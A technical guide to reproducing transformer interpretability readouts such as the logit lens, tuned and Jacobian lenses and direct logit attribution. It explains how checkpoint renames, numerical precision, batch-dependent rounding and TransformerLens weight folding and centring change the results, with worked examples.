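# Reproducing interpretability results across model weights, normalisation and basis choices

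## What a residual-stream readout is and what it depends on

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind current chat assistants, predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which interpretability researchers try to interpret. One popular way to do this is with a readout, which is any procedure that converts an activation from the middle of the network into something a person can understand, most often a ranked list of words.

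Readouts take little compute and are easy to inspect, so many published claims rest on them, such as that a model's answer is fixed by layer 20 or that one particular component pushes the output towards the right name. These claims can be hard to reproduce. Two people can load what they take to be the same model, apply what they take to be the same method, and get different numbers and sometimes different words, even if neither has made a mistake. One may have used a newer version of the weights, a software library that rewrote the weights while loading them, or code that skipped a normalisation step. Following a single token through the model helps show where such differences arise.

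### From token to logit

The model first looks up the token in a table, the embedding, to get a vector of d numbers (hundreds in a small model, possibly tens of thousands in a large one). At each token position, the residual stream starts as this vector, and every later layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to each other.

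The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (a small feed-forward network). An attention layer has several heads, and each head copies information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. An MLP works on each position separately. Both follow the same routine, which is to take the residual vector, normalise it, compute something from it and add the result back to the unnormalised vector. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything that block $\ell$ adds, then

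$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

and the vector after the last block, $h_L$, is just the embedding plus the sum of all these additions. The model normalises $h_L$ once more (the final norm) and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L).$$

The result is one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Because of that division, adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, and so, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out, logits have no absolute scale. A logit of 12 means nothing alone; the gap between two tokens' logits does. (Their primer writes vectors as rows and gives each token a column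 of $W_U$. It is the same matrix transposed, but anyone who mixes code from the two conventions has to remember the transpose.)

The norm comes in two common kinds. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead:

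$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{r(h)}, \quad r(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.) For example, if h = (4, 2, 0, 2), with every γ at 1 and every β at 0, LayerNorm gives (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) and RMSNorm gives (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). If we add 1 to every coordinate of h, LayerNorm's output stays the same, but RMSNorm's becomes (1.51, 0.90, 0.30, 0.90). This difference will matter when libraries subtract means from weights.

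### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The simplest readout applies the end of the model to the middle of it:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

This readout, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits it to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who found in 2020 that the intermediate vectors of OpenAI's GPT-2 decode into predictions that converge fairly steadily on the final one.

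The name "logit lens" doesn't fully specify the computation. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on how uncertainty arises in language models, describes the logit lens as applying $W_U$ directly to the hidden state. That is a fair summary, but code written from it instead of the formula would omit the normalisation. Belrose and colleagues also describe an extended version, which runs the vector through the model's last layer before decoding it. They use it for GPT-Neo, a family of open models on which the plain lens fails to extract useful information. A "logit lens result on GPT-Neo" could therefore come from either of two formulas.

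The plain lens also has trouble on the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, where Belrose and colleagues found that its top word in more than half the layers is often just the input token. They also found a systematic bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. At most layers, the lens's average prediction over many positions differs from the model's own average prediction by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from one family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

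Direct logit attribution starts from the other end. It takes the final logit of some token and splits it among the components that wrote to the residual stream, so that a researcher can see which heads and MLPs pushed the prediction up or down. Since $h_L$ is a sum of component outputs, the split would be trivial but for the final norm, whose denominator depends on the whole sum. The usual remedy is to hold that denominator at the value it took in the actual run. With $w_t$ for token t's row of $W_U$ and c for one component's output,

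$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c) = w_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(h_L)}\right).$$

For RMSNorm, the formula has no μ, and $r(h_L)$ replaces σ. For LayerNorm, a term $w_t\cdot\beta$ remains that belongs to no component. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes this fixed-scale version and explains that fixing the scale makes the norm linear, so the contributions can be summed.

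The contributions nearly add up in practice. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how three models of three to four billion parameters learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt. In that study, the contributions sum to the model's logit within 0.05 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), they total 0.04 more than the exact gap of 4.31 logits. The algebra is exact, so these differences presumably come from rounding or from small terms left out.

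Other papers give different formulas for direct logit attribution. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues multiplies the component's output by $W_U$ without any normalisation. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies a LayerNorm to each component separately. Taken literally, this gives each component its own denominator, so the contributions no longer sum to the logit. A reader who sees only "direct logit attribution" in a methods section can't tell which formula the code uses.

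The attribution is also easy to overinterpret. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on a Columbia University site, warns that additive updates don't make the residual stream linear in any sense that helps researchers much. The attribution only divides up the logit from a completed run. Removing a component changes the input to every later block, so the logit may not fall by the amount attributed to that component.

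### Readouts that need fitting

The logit lens assumes that a vector in layer 10 uses the same coordinates as a vector in the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the hidden states drift apart as layers get further from each other, and their tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ trained for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

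Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the decoded distribution and the model's final one. It starts from the identity matrix and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens is for estimating how much of the final prediction is already available at a given depth.

The Jacobian lens is newer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it, and the AI company Anthropic announced the work in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final residual vector per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of the intermediate one. The method averages this table over token positions and over a thousand text samples, then uses the average as a stand-in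 for all the remaining layers:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Because t′ ranges over the current and later positions, the output lists words that the activation disposes the model to produce, either immediately or later. (Implementations differ in how they sum and average over positions.) Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues report that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens still finds interpretable words, though its output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. They also report that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer on prompts where the model passes through an unspoken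 intermediate step. Although they developed the competing Jacobian lens, this result is what one would expect, because the tuned lens is trained on the final answer.

The same paper uses single rows of $W_U J_\ell$ as directions, one per vocabulary token, for detecting or changing a concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) builds the corresponding direction with the final norm's γ multiplied in. The two methods generally give different directions for the same word, unless γ has the same value in every coordinate or a library has already multiplied it into $W_U$.

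A sparse autoencoder doesn't go through the vocabulary at all. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. In its common form,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}f + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training keeps $\hat h$ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that switch it on. The purpose is to find concepts that no single token or coordinate stands for. *Sparse Readout Prism* combines this with direct logit attribution, and its example shows how much a finer split can change the picture. Ordinary attribution gave the last layer +0.7 logits, which looks minor. Split into features, the same layer had +3.5 logits from features for verifying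 and checking, most of it cancelled by features pulling the other way.

### Three things "reproduced" can mean

A researcher who reports reproducing a readout may mean that the model gave the same output probabilities, that the intermediate numbers agreed, or that the interpretation held up. People tend to check the output probabilities, since that is easy, and hope the other two hold, but either can fail even when the output probabilities match.

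Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, "without changing model behavior". For example, a toy model might have a two-dimensional residual stream, no normalisation, and a vocabulary of "yes" and "no". If its final vector on some prompt is (3, 1), and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no", the logits are 3 and 1 and "yes" gets a probability of 0.88. Rotating the whole model by a quarter turn sends every vector (x, y) to (−y, x), so the final vector becomes (−1, 3), the row for "yes" becomes (0, 1) and the row for "no" becomes (−1, 0). The logits are still 3 and 1, and the two versions give the same outputs on every prompt, but the first coordinate of the final vector has changed from 3 to −1.

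After the rotation, a logit lens that uses the rotated model's own unembedding still ranks "yes" first, but a claim that the first coordinate is high when the model is about to agree is now false. Someone who applies the original model's unembedding to an activation saved from the rotated model gets logits of −1 and 3, and would wrongly report that the model was about to refuse.

Two readouts of the same model's activations can also differ on when a prediction takes shape. Belrose and colleagues open with an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which, on one passage of text, the tuned lens finds interpretable predictions before layer 21 and the logit lens does not.

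An interpretation can also reproduce across models with different weights when none of the numbers do. Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout their prompts and measured how far the model's preference moved: 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, 5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and 4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. The attention heads involved vary between models, so a claim about a particular head would not reproduce, but the label's identity travels by the same route in all three.

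### What to settle, and in what order

A readout depends on seven choices. Settling them roughly in this order helps, because an error in an early choice makes the later checks hard to interpret.

1. The weights. A model's name can cover several checkpoints (saved sets of weights), and *U-Space* notes that an average Jacobian is specific to one of them. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, ran into this with Google's Gemma: the shared lens came from the base model, so the study fitted a new one for the instruction-tuned version.
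2. The numerical precision. Gao and Gao ran their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.
3. The processing. Some libraries fold a norm's γ and β into the next layer, or subtract means from the weights, which preserves the output probabilities and changes the activations.
4. The norm, meaning which kind, applied to which vector, and with whose denominator.
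5. The hook point, the named place in the computation where the code picks up the activation. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which carries the Jacobian lens over to Mamba models, takes derivatives of the last block's output before the final norm. One step later, the vector is a different one.
6. The basis, or coordinate axes, as in the quarter turn above.
7. The fitted tool, if there is one. A downloaded tuned lens, Jacobian lens or sparse autoencoder has the other six choices built into it, as made by whoever fitted it.

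## Fix the checkpoint, the numerical precision and the software

Most open models are hosted on the website Hugging Face, which stores each one in a repository, a folder of weights, tokenizer files and documentation with a history of every change. Each saved change is a commit with a 40-character identifier. A branch is a label that can move from one commit to another, and the default branch, "main", points to the newest commit. Someone who loads a model by name alone gets whichever commit "main" points to at the time.

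Updates to a published model usually change nothing important, but one update replaced the weights behind the name of a Pythia model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced this family of small and medium-sized models. Interpretability researchers like it because every size was trained on the same public data in the same order, and because EleutherAI, the research group behind it, publishes 154 checkpoints from each training run. Until 27 February 2026, the name "EleutherAI/pythia-14m" led to a model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, with duplicate documents removed. According to EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-14M*, the name now leads to a model trained on the standard Pile, and the old model has moved to "pythia-14m-deduped". A script that loaded the model by this name in January 2026 and again in March would have loaded two different networks of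 the same shape, with no error message.

The mix-up affected PolyPythias, a published study that retrained small Pythia models from different random seeds to see how much chance affects the result. Pythia Paths, a third-party set of notes on the suite, reports that at the 14M and 31M sizes, seed 0 was trained on the deduplicated Pile and seeds 1 to 9 on the standard Pile. Comparisons between seed 0 and the others therefore partly measure a difference in data. The error could be traced because the archived evaluations recorded the exact commit of each seed-0 model.

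### Other ways a name falls short

The same model can be listed under more than one name. For example, the shared tuned lens for GPT-2 lists its model as "gpt2", but Hugging Face now files that model under "openai-community/gpt2".

Other names differ by a few letters but refer to very different weights. *jspace lenses*, by solarkyle, shares one Jacobian lens for Google's instruction-tuned gemma-4-12B-it and another for an "abliterated" copy, which someone edited to stop it refusing requests. The two models have the same dimensions, so either lens would load on either model.

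Quantised copies store the weights in fewer bits to save memory, and they are sometimes the only version a researcher can run. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, for instance, fits its lens on the official 4-bit copy of a model with about 950 billion parameters.

### The two Pythia suites

A larger change to Pythia came in 2023, when EleutherAI retrained the whole suite and gave the new models the names of the old ones. The old models got the suffix "-v0". The commit history of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-deduped-v0* (2023) dates the v0 tag to 29 March, and the project's changelog announced the new versions on 3 April. (EleutherAI had also relabelled the sizes that January, so that the former 1.3B became 1.4B, for example. None of the old size labels matches a new one, which makes that renaming much less dangerous.)

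The card for EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* lists the changes. All sizes now train on batches of about 2 million tokens; the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had used 4 million. The learning rate now falls to a tenth of its peak in every model, whereas it had fallen to zero in the two largest. EleutherAI also switched to Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention, and added checkpoints from very early in training.

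The checkpoint labels also changed meaning. Pythia Paths explains that for the three v0 sizes with the larger batches, "step1000" refers to the 500th training step, because EleutherAI doubled the labels to make them comparable by number of tokens.

EleutherAI found that retraining the Pythia models made no difference to benchmark performance, but that doesn't mean the old and new models are interchangeable. In the forum post *Pythia-160m vs Pythia-160m-v0*, the user prshnthrv reported a perplexity of 11.80 for the old 160M model and 12.92 for the new one on part of the Pile's test set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the gap is about 0.09 nats per token. The same user found that the average logit had risen from 0.016 to 0.091. The logit difference might mean nothing, since logits have no absolute scale, but that can't explain the perplexity gap. The perplexity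 gap is one user's measurement, though, and nobody on the thread confirmed it.

The retraining made the names of the shared tuned lenses misleading, because the lenses had also been stored under the plain model names. In *pythia-rename*, levmckinney added "-v0" to seven lens folders without changing the files inside, and made the online demo load the v0 version of the 410M model. Without that edit, the demo would have applied a lens fitted to the old weights to the new model. The code would have run normally because both versions have 24 layers and 1,024 residual dimensions.

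New lenses took longer. The training log in levmckinney's *pythia-6.9b-deduped* (2023) records a six-hour run on two A100 GPUs on 5 May. AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* collection has separate lenses for the old and new weights at seven sizes, but only the v0 lens at 1B. A researcher who wants a tuned lens at that size has to use the v0 model or train a new lens.

### Pinning a revision

Hugging Face's loading functions accept a `revision`, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit identifier. Only the commit identifier is fixed. The Pythia model cards give examples with `revision="step3000"`, which is a branch that its owner can move.

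There is also a catch in how the files arrive. A reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that the usual loading function can go back to the branch name when it downloads a further file. If the owner updates the branch halfway through, the user could end up with files from two commits. The function `snapshot_download` looks up the commit once and takes everything from there:

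```python
import torch
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

path = snapshot_download(
    "EleutherAI/pythia-1b-deduped-v0",
    revision="021f79f50ff000ae1c159e22402ffec62284664d")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(path, dtype=torch.float32)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path)
```

That identifier comes from the configuration file of the matching tuned lens. The older GPT-2 lens files recorded little more than dimensions. In *Lens Migration*, levmckinney added the commit and a fingerprint of the unembedding.

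The commit in the example added the v0 tag to the README and didn't change the weights. Two different commits can hold the same weights, so someone who finds different commits should compare the digests of the weight files before concluding that the models differ. The result can depend on the file format. EleutherAI describes "main" and "step143000" as the same checkpoint, but Pythia Paths found that they point to different commits for the 70M model trained on deduplicated data. The PyTorch weight files match, but those in the newer safetensors format don't. A later file conversion could explain the difference, but the repository doesn't record the reason.

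A pinned commit still leaves several things open:

- The tokenizer loads through a separate call. If only the model's call has a revision, the tokenizer comes from the current "main".
- The program that runs the weights usually comes from the installed version of Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. Some repositories instead supply their own Python code, which may sit in a different repository and then needs its own `code_revision`.
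- The chat template, which wraps a conversation in the markers an instruction-tuned model expects, comes with the tokenizer, but its output can vary. The template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date by default, so the same script produces a different prompt tomorrow.
- Some code puts a special start token before the text. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, does this by default, whereas the ordinary GPT-2 tokenizer doesn't. The extra token shifts every position by one and gives every later token something else to attend to. Applying a chat template and then tokenising the result can also add the start token twice.

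Publishing the exact list of token IDs lets anyone repeating the work feed them straight to the model, without having to match the tokenizer, template and start token separately.

A replication also needs the version number of the readout software. When moving the shared tuned lenses to a rewritten class, levmckinney warned that the new class would return different logits but very similar probabilities. A test comparing the two versions would therefore fail on raw logits but probably pass on probabilities.

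### How far readouts move when the weights move

Few measurements show how wrong a lens will be if it was computed for slightly different weights. The most detailed come from *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an unreviewed model card that reports Jacobian lenses computed at 24 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It passed 32 fixed random directions through the layer-20 Jacobian and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

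Two lenses for the same checkpoint, fitted on separate samples of 25 documents, had a similarity of 0.9870. This is the noise floor, since only the text differed. Lenses for checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, late in training, had a similarity of 0.9735. Measured as distance from 1, the difference between checkpoints was 0.0265, only about twice the 0.0130 difference between document samples.

The noise floor applies to fits of that size. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand text samples. If the sampling errors average out like independent errors, using forty times as many samples would cut the 0.0130 to roughly 0.0003, and the same drift in training would stand out.

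Cosine similarity can also make two lenses look much more alike than they are. On the Olmo card, a model with random, untrained weights has a raw similarity of 0.509 with the fully trained model, although it has learned nothing. Because layers only add to the residual stream, every Jacobian contains a copy of the identity matrix. For a direction v,

$$J^\top v = v + (J-I)^\top v,$$

and the two models share the first term whatever they have learned. Suppose that v = (1, 0, 0), that one model's layers add (0, 1, 0) and that the other's add (0, 0, 1). The additions have nothing in common, but the totals, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The remedy is to subtract v before comparing. That brings the example down to 0, and it brings the untrained Olmo model down to 0.008. It isn't clear from the card whether the 0.9870 and 0.9735 are raw similarities. If they are, the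 parts of the lens that reflect learning differ by more than those figures suggest.

Fine-tuning changes a model more than a few late training steps do. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues reported that a tuned lens fitted to a base model transfers well to a fine-tuned version of it. But they tested the models and fine-tuning of the time, and the result may not carry over to a Jacobian lens, which isn't trained to match final predictions.

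More recently, solarkyle trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from ten summary statistics of the Jacobian lens's output on one Gemma 4 model, then applied it to other Gemma 4 models without retraining. It scored between 0.74 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only after solarkyle rescaled each statistic separately for each model, so a broad pattern carried over but the raw numbers did not. This is little evidence about whether a lens fitted to one model works on another, because solarkyle had fitted a lens to each model.

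There is even less evidence on quantised weights. The same collection contains data from a check that a lens survives 4-bit quantisation, but its card gives no figures. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* avoids the transfer problem by fitting directly on the 4-bit weights. Lenses fitted on separate halves of its 250 prompts had a median similarity of 0.997 at the same layer, measured by centred kernel alignment. This measure ignores rotations and overall scale, so the figure is not comparable with Olmo's 0.9870. It shows that the fit is stable on the quantised model, but a comparison with the full-precision model would need a separate lens. Until someone publishes that comparison, it seems safest to treat a quantised copy as a different model.

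### Why the order of addition matters

Even with identical weights and tokens, two computers can produce different activations, because they store most numbers approximately. Among the usual formats, float32 uses 23 bits for a number's digits, float16 uses 10 and bfloat16 uses 7. In bfloat16 the next number after 1 is 1.0078, so 1.00012 rounds to 1.

Rounding after every addition makes the order of the additions matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If we start with 1 + 0.0016, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 also rounds back to 1. In float32 both orders give the same answer.

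The gaps between representable numbers grow with the numbers, so a residual stream that gets larger as layers add to it is subject to larger rounding errors. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart. If a coordinate is 100 and a layer adds 0.2, the result rounds back to 100, and after ten such layers the coordinate would still be 100 instead of 102. In float32 the gap at that size is less than 0.00001, so the coordinate would reach about 102.

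This can also make direct logit attribution inaccurate. The code usually records each layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the attribution would count ten contributions of 0.2 that never changed the stream. Converting the saved residual vector to float32 afterwards doesn't recover the lost information.

### Batch size, attention and hardware

Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial sums, but the forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose order depends on which processor finishes first. Yuan and colleagues, like many others, attribute numerical differences to random variation in that finishing order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes their explanation and disagrees with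 it.

According to the lab, the order of addition changes mainly with the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once. GPU programs split a sum differently for small and large batches. In a deliberately extreme demonstration, the lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's result should be mathematically identical in both cases, but the largest difference was 1,669, in sums whose individual terms ran up to a million. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the outputs look random to any one user.

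In both accounts, changing the setup changes the numbers, as Yuan and colleagues measured. The accounts differ on what happens when the setup stays the same, and the lab's repeated multiplications are good evidence on that point. If a researcher runs the same script twice on the same machine, with the same software and batches, and gets different activations, it is worth looking for a bug before attributing the difference to the GPU.

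When a model generates text, it caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some attention programs sum over the cached tokens and the new ones separately. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, in blocks of 32. Handled separately, they need five blocks, but a single pass over all 128 tokens needs four, so the additions happen in a different order. An activation saved during generation may therefore differ slightly from one saved by running the finished text through the model again. The Transformers library offers several attention programs, and setting `attn_implementation` explicitly avoids relying on the default, which can depend on the library version and the hardware.

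Fitting a lens may be less repeatable than applying one. According to the lab, the backward pass of FlashAttention, a common operation that computes derivatives, depends in some versions on which processor finishes first. Two fits of a Jacobian lens on the same machine and text could therefore differ in their last digits, although this difference should be tiny compared with the difference between fits to different samples of documents.

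### What can flip a top token

Whether rounding changes a ranked list depends on how close the candidates' scores are. Yuan and colleagues give an example of two bfloat16 runs that diverged. "Know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91% in one run, compared with 46.64% and 46.65% in the other. The difference between the two logits had changed by 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could turn a lead of almost six percentage points into a tie.

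When a model generates text, one such flip changes everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. On AIME'24, a set of competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups in bfloat16 and 0 in float32. (That set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three answers.)

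Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result on a larger model, Qwen3-235B. It asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and received 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used GPU programs that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

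These figures overstate the problem for most readouts. A logit lens on a fixed prompt reads the same tokens every time, so an early flip can't change the text that follows. This is another reason to save the token IDs, particularly when the model generated the text being studied. Numerical differences can still change the top token if the top two are nearly tied at the position being read. Near-ties are probably more common in the middle layers, where often no token scores far above the rest, so a claim such as "the answer first reaches the top at layer 17" is more fragile than a claim about the final prediction. Reporting the gap between the top two tokens helps readers judge how fragile a claim is.

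In float32, changing the GPU or batch size should alter only the late decimals of the logits, so tokens should change order only if they are almost exactly tied. In bfloat16, the same change can reorder tokens whose logits are about 0.1 apart. Different weights, an extra start token or a changed chat template can reorder tokens however far apart their logits are, because the model is doing a different calculation. If a token that clearly ranked first in the original result comes second in a float32 reproduction, rounding is unlikely to be the cause.

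Float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16, which is fine for a small Pythia model but may be impractical for a large one. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast is a compromise that stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each one to float32 just before using it. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. If even LayerCast is too demanding, running one prompt at a time on the same type of GPU at least keeps the order of addition the same.

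## Work out what folding and centring do to the weights

Two researchers can load the same commit at the same precision and still have different weights in memory, because some libraries rewrite the weights while loading them. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a published copy of the library's source code, has switches for five such changes, four on by default. As long as the model's architecture allows the change, none of the five alters the output probabilities, apart from rounding.

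Folding and centring make a checkpoint's weights simpler and easier to interpret. A checkpoint often splits one quantity between two parameters, which folding merges. It also contains numbers that have no effect on any prediction, which centring removes. However, they also change some of the activations and directions that readouts use.

A small made-up example covers most of the steps. Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream, LayerNorm, and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. Its final residual vector is x = (4, 1, 1) at one position and y = (1, 1, 4) at another. The final norm has γ = (1, 3, 1) and β = 0, and the unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, −1, 0) for B and (0, 0, −1) for C.

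The mean of x is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.414. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the standardised vector x̂ = (1.414, −0.707, −0.707). Multiplying by γ gives (1.414, −2.121, −0.707), and the unembedding maps that to logits of 1.414 for A, 2.121 for B and 0.707 for C. B has the highest probability, 0.58.

### Folding the norm's scale and bias

In most models, a norm comes just before each matrix that reads from the residual stream. If that matrix is W and its bias is b, the layer computes W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b. Multiplying each coordinate by its own γ is the same as multiplying by a matrix with γ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

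$$W(\gamma\odot\hat x+\beta)+b=(W\,\mathrm{diag}\,\gamma)\,\hat x+(W\beta+b).$$

Folding stores W diag γ as the new matrix and Wβ + b as the new bias, so the norm only standardises. In the example, B's row changes from (0, −1, 0) to (0, −3, 0), but the logits are still 1.414, 2.121 and 0.707. The library's notes, *further comments*, argue that it never makes sense to think of W and γ as separate objects.

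Folding alone leaves the residual stream unchanged, because each layer still receives the same vector and adds the same output. Only the activation between the norm and the matrix changes. In the example, it goes from (1.414, −2.121, −0.707) to (1.414, −0.707, −0.707). Anyone who takes W_U out of the model for a readout also needs to know whether γ is already folded into it.

An older copy of the code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/*, folds β before γ because the new bias is calculated from the original W. With one-dimensional values W = 2, γ = 3, β = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes 2(3x̂ + 1) = 6x̂ + 2. Folding γ first would change W to 6, and the bias would wrongly come out as 6 instead of 2.

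Folding can also create parameters that the checkpoint doesn't have. GPT-Neo has no biases on its queries, keys and values, so TransformerLens's `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module creates zero biases and adds the Wβ term to them. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias in the checkpoint either, but folding gives it one, with a number for each token. A logit lens that uses the folded W_U without this bias will be wrong by a different amount for each token. GPT-2 also uses a single matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Only the unembedding comes after a norm, so folding changes it but not the embedding, and the library has to store them as separate matrices.

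Gated MLPs multiply two projections of the same input together. The older TransformerLens code folded β into the bias for one of these projections but not the other. This rarely matters because most gated models use RMSNorm, which has no β, but a gated model with LayerNorm biases would have been folded incorrectly.

For LayerNorm models, the folding switch also centres the reading weights by giving each row of W a mean of zero. The coordinates of x̂ always add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every entry of a row doesn't change the row's product with x̂. B's row goes from (0, −3, 0) to (1, −2, 1), and its product with x̂ is still 2.121. Centring the reading weights changes no activations, but it matters when comparing rows of W_U between two copies of a model.

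### Centring the weights that write to the residual stream

If every layer that reads the residual stream starts with a LayerNorm, the mean of the residual vector has no effect on anything, and the model can remove it earlier. Writing **1** for the vector of all ones,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h-\mu(h)\mathbf 1\big).$$

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The residual vector will therefore have a mean of zero if everything added to it does. A layer that writes $W_{\text{out}}a+b_{\text{out}}$ will always write a zero-mean vector if each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ has a mean of zero and so does $b_{\text{out}}$. TransformerLens subtracts these means from the token embedding, from any position embedding added to the stream, and from the output matrices and biases of every attention and MLP layer. (It stores matrices transposed, so its code takes the mean along the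 other axis.)

The layers then compute exactly what they did before, but the residual stream is different. In the example, x = (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1) and y = (1, 1, 4) becomes (−1, −1, 2). The length of x falls from 4.243 to 2.449, and the cosine similarity between x and y changes from +0.5 to −0.5. A researcher using the raw weights would therefore correctly report that the two vectors point in broadly similar directions, and one using the centred weights would correctly report the opposite.

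For a vector with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of its squared length that centring removes is

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The share is two thirds for x, which is extreme because the example has only three coordinates and a large mean. It may be much smaller in a real model, and anyone with a saved activation can calculate it. If it is 1%, centring will hardly affect lengths, but it could still affect the cosine between two vectors that are almost at right angles.

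Subtracting the mean from each raw residual vector gives the vector the centred model would have produced. The centred vector no longer contains the mean, so recovering the raw vector requires running the raw model.

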